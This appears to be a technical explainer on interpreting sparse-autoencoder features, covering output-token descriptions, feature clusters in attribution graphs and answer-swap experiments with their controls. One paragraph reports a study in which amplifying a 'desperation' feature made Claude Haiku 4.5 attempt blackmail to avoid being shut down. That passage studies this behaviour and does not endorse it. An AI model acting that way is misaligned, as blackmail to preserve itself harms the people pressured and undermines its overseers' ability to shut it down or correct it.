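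They tested two ways of finding the tokens a feature promotes. One multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token:

w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before this last step. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses most. The calculation takes very little compute, but it skips the layers between the feature and the output and works less well for features in early layers. The other method runs 32 short passages through the model, sets the feature to a high value, and averages the change in each token's score. This average includes the effects of later layers.

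A language model turned the tokens into descriptions. To test a description, a judge saw three sets of texts and had to pick the one written while the model had the described feature turned up. The other two were written with other features turned up, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on output tokens usually did better on this test, while descriptions based on top activations were better at predicting what makes the feature fire. The gaps were sometimes 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

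The task was still hard, with scores of about 66% for features that describe the model's running activity and only 45% to 50% for features of MLP outputs. The transcoder features in attribution graphs also write to MLP outputs, so their scores would probably be closer to the lower range.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. All the descriptions had passed the tests for both input and output, so simple mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the differences. A name based only on texts would therefore leave something out for more than half of these features.

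Output tokens can also suggest new probe texts. The researchers took 1,850 features that had never fired on a standard corpus and wrote prompts for them from the promoted and suppressed tokens. These prompts made 576 of the features fire, 423 of them with only one token after the usual start marker. The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some of these successes may be due to the number of attempts. The approach would still be easy to apply to a cluster. For example, if the features in a "Texas" cluster promote "Houston" and "Alamo", those words belong in the probe texts.

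Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so their method could give a description about Austin to a feature that makes "Austin" less likely. Some features may also have no informative output tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change where the model attends without matching any recognisable word in the input or output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes ways to measure whether a feature mainly tracks the input or affects the output, and to sort features on that basis before steering with them.

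### Two features for "green"

A feature's top activations and promoted tokens can both fit a name even when the feature has no effect on the model's answer. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that fire when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both also fire on "green" in texts about code, promote words for green, and are in similar layers, so anyone naming clusters would group them together. But suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

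The feature that matters connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

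"Green" is an accurate name for both features, but testing them as one cluster would be misleading. Suppressing the cluster on the question about grass would change the answer, which would seem to confirm the name for both features even though one of them had no effect on the answer.

To see whether connections help more generally, the researchers built 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A ranking that places the correct feature r-th out of n scores (r − 1)/(n − 1), so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

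| Evidence about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top activations | 0.457 |
| Top activations and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top activations and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top activations, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Even with all the evidence, the correct feature in a group of five would have an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 by chance. The researchers chose difficult groups, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact numbers.

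Testing matters more for names that describe behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found several features that the label "desperation" would fit, and tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Turning up one of these features made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail instead of refusing. Turning up the others did not, and their connections suggested that they were about discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

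An attribution graph already contains the edges between features on its prompt, so comparing the strongest outgoing edges of a cluster's members is a quick first step. The note uses connections weighted by how often features fire together across many texts, which is more general.

### Swapping one answer for another

Patel and colleagues lowered the probability of the right answer by switching off the cluster for the missing state, which shows that the cluster matters to the answer. Birardi and Paulo set a harder test. If the names are right, a researcher should be able to use them to choose which features to change to get a particular new answer.

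Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is", which the model completes with "Indianapolis". To make it answer for Minnesota instead, the procedure works as follows:

1. Build graphs and named clusters for both the Indiana prompt and the matching Minnesota prompt.
2. Use the names to sort the clusters into three fields: the city in the prompt, the state and the capital.
3. On the Indiana prompt, multiply the contributions of the Indiana clusters by −2 and those of the Minnesota clusters by 20.
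4. Let the model write about ten tokens and check whether the Minnesota answer appears.

With the state and capital clusters changed, the model answered "St", the start of "St. Paul". In another domain, after a swap from Nike to Tesla, the model gave "Elon" a probability of about 82% as the founder's name.

The multiplier of −2 reverses a feature's contribution, although Birardi and Paulo describe it as driving the contribution close to zero. Reversal is a stronger change than switching the feature off, which may help explain why the old answer disappears so easily. With all three fields changed, the old answer disappeared in 92.8% of swaps between states, but also in 83.4% of swaps with random features. For books, products and paintings, the random features removed it more often than the named clusters did. The loss of an answer is therefore weak evidence for a name unless the researcher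 compares it with the effect of random features. A specific new answer is much less likely to appear by accident.

### How often the answer followed the names

The main comparison has two controls. The random control changes the same number of features in each layer as the named set, all from outside the named clusters. The influence control changes the most influential features in each graph, adding features until their total influence matches the named set's.

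| | US states | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields, default strength | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| Best fields for the domain, default strength | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| Best fields and strength for each pair | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
| Random control | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Influence control | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The highest success rates depend on choosing the best result for each pair after seeing the output. The options include all seven ways to change one, two or three of the fields. If a swap failed at the default strength, the researchers also searched for a better strength. The second row is a better estimate of the success rate with a fixed rule, although the researchers also chose the best fields for it using the same data.

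The choice of which clusters to change matters a lot, because including those for what the model reads usually lowers the success rate. Changing only the "book" clusters succeeded for 63.3% of book pairs, and adding the "author" clusters raised this to 66.7%. When the researchers also changed the clusters for the character named in the prompt, success fell to 5.6%. Averaged over the four domains, changing only the clusters for the prompt's own entity succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the intermediate step alone and 24.7% for the answer alone. A name such as "Fort Wayne" may still be a correct claim about the input, but it isn't a good guide to controlling the answer.

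The test for success is also lenient. An output passes if it gives the full answer, if its first token forms part of the answer, or if any sufficiently long content word from the answer appears anywhere in the text. Read literally, this would count "Oklahoma" as naming Oklahoma City. A swap from *La Grande Jatte* to *Water Lilies* passed even though "Georges" remained the top answer and "Claude", which already ranked third before the swap, reached a probability of only about 6%. The same rule applies to the controls, so it inflates the absolute rates more than the differences.

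There is also less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. The 2,450 pairs of states come from 50 states, and the other domains contain only 10 to 12 entities each. If the clusters for one state are bad, up to 49 swaps towards it may fail for the same reason. The very small p-values in the paper are calculated as if these pairs were independent.

### Whether the controls had the same chances

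For each pair, the named clusters could succeed with any of seven combinations of fields, at the default strength or a tuned one. The random control had three sets of features with the same choice of strengths, and the influence control had only one. The named clusters therefore had more chances to succeed than the random features, although Birardi and Paulo call that comparison symmetric because they searched for the best strength on both sides.

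If each set has an independent chance of success, giving the random control seven sets would raise its success rate from 0.7% to about 1.6% for states, and from 7.6% to about 17% for products. Giving the influence control seven sets would raise its rate to about 26% for states, 27% for books, 7% for products and 40% for paintings. These rough estimates are probably too high, because real sets would overlap. Even so, the named clusters still succeed clearly more often than the controls in every domain except paintings.

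The results for paintings were weak, probably in part because the answer is an ambiguous first name, such as "Claude". On the 56 pairs where the researchers ran both methods, the named clusters succeeded for 16.1% and the influence control for 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

The published numbers also contain some errors. One table gives the random control a 4.6% success rate for states when each set is counted separately at the default strength. If that is right, the success rate based on the best result per pair can't be as low as 0.7%. It could be almost 14% if each success came from a different pair, even before the search for better strengths, though that is still far below 72.8%. For products, the comparison with the influence control lists 132 pairs and gives the named clusters a success rate of 50.0%, not 41.7%. The counts fit 90 pairs exactly, so the comparison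 probably covers only part of the data.

### Four features or ninety-six

The Dallas graph allows a more direct test of names because people have also annotated it by hand. Birardi and Paulo started from each of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin", changing only which Dallas features they amplified.

| Features amplified | States where the swap worked | Average features per attempt |
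|---|---|---|
| Automatic clusters | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human clusters | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| Human clusters with shuffled names | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The shuffled names are the most informative control. They use the same 22 features as the human clusters and had the same seven combinations of fields and the same search for a better strength, so extra attempts alone don't produce "Austin", and the name has to lead to the right features. The comparison is imperfect because the shuffled sets had, on average, less than a third of the influence of the correctly named ones. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how much this difference matters.

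An earlier version of the influence control also supports this. The researchers had accidentally used the automatic names to choose which features to amplify. With the names, the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features worked for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states. Without them, the rates were 6%, 12% and 2%, so most of the control's apparent success had come from the names.

Replacement and completeness scores don't depend on names, so shuffling the names in the human annotation wouldn't change them, even though the right names worked for 38 states and the shuffled ones for none. In Birardi's five early graphs, reducing the full graph to its clusters lowered average completeness from 0.90 to 0.83 and replacement from 0.70 to 0.54, because he dropped some features.

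The automatic clusters worked for two more states than the human ones, too small a difference to matter. Only the human clusters worked for Missouri and North Dakota, and only the automatic ones worked for Colorado. The human clusters needed just four or so features per attempt. If four well-chosen features can change the answer, most of the 96 in the automatic set could have the wrong name without affecting the result.

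However, some of them may have an effect. In swaps towards Facebook, Birardi and Paulo tried amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of the 67 features they normally amplify. None of these smaller sets worked at any strength. This could mean that the model needs many of the features, or just that influence is a bad way to choose which ones to amplify.

A researcher could test the sharing claim by repeating the swap with random halves of the cluster. If the swap succeeds much more often when a particular feature is included, that feature belongs in the cluster. A feature that makes no difference in any combination needs other evidence for its name. Testing random halves takes many more runs than swapping the whole cluster once, but that single swap doesn't test the sharing claim.

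### What failed swaps reveal

A failed swap doesn't always mean that a name is wrong. The strength may be too high. In a swap from Indiana to Arkansas, the model wrote the meaningless "tonode" at a strength of 20 but "Little Rock" at 5. Most of the working strengths found by a search were near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the default, and raising the strength to 50 or more fixed none of the 80 near misses that the researchers tried. Attention may also be the cause, because the graphs hold it fixed but the swaps let it change, so an effect missing from the graph can interfere. An output that is fluent and specific but wrong, though, may be evidence about the name.

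The researchers changed only the "company" clusters to swap Windows for Oculus in a question about who founded the company. The new answer should have been Palmer Luckey. Instead, "Rift" reached a probability of about 55% as the next word, while "Palmer" stayed near zero. The Oculus Rift is a product, so Birardi and Paulo suspect that these clusters represent products. But "Rift" is also the word that most naturally follows "Oculus", so a feature that simply detects the company's name could promote it. The swap shows that "company" describes poorly what these clusters do, though it doesn't settle whether they respond to the company or to what it makes.

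The "Kansas" cluster failed more subtly. When the researchers tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming a city in Kansas instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the cluster represents cities in Kansas rather than Topeka specifically.

Another possibility is that "Kansas" is the right name and "Say (Montpelier)", the name of the suppressed cluster, is wrong. Some "Say (X)" features, including those whose name changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", probably help the model output any state capital. If the Vermont graph has similar features under "Say (Montpelier)", the swap would suppress them as part of the old answer. The model would then represent the answer as being in Kansas but be less likely to output the state's capital.

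Asking several questions about the same state would help separate these explanations. If a cluster represents Kansas, amplifying it should make the model answer "Topeka" for the capital and "Wichita" for the largest city. If the cluster only promotes "Topeka", amplifying it should push the model towards that word for both questions. A cluster for cities in Kansas might produce any Kansas city for either question. Deciding on the expected answers in advance helps here, as it does with near-miss texts.

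In the last example, a swap towards *Huckleberry Finn* should have made the model name Mark Twain. The researchers amplified the "Finn" and "uckleberry" clusters, but "Mark" reached only about 8%, and the model wrote the fragment "'s first novel". Birardi and Paulo suggest that the clusters interfered with each other and that the "Finn" cluster contained features unrelated to the book because "Finn" also appears as part of other words.

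Merging the two clusters would make the diagram easier to read but wouldn't change the result of this swap, because the swap already amplified every feature in both. It would be better to test these features on texts about Finland, people named Finn and other novels by Twain, and then repeat the swap without the features that respond to the wrong subject.
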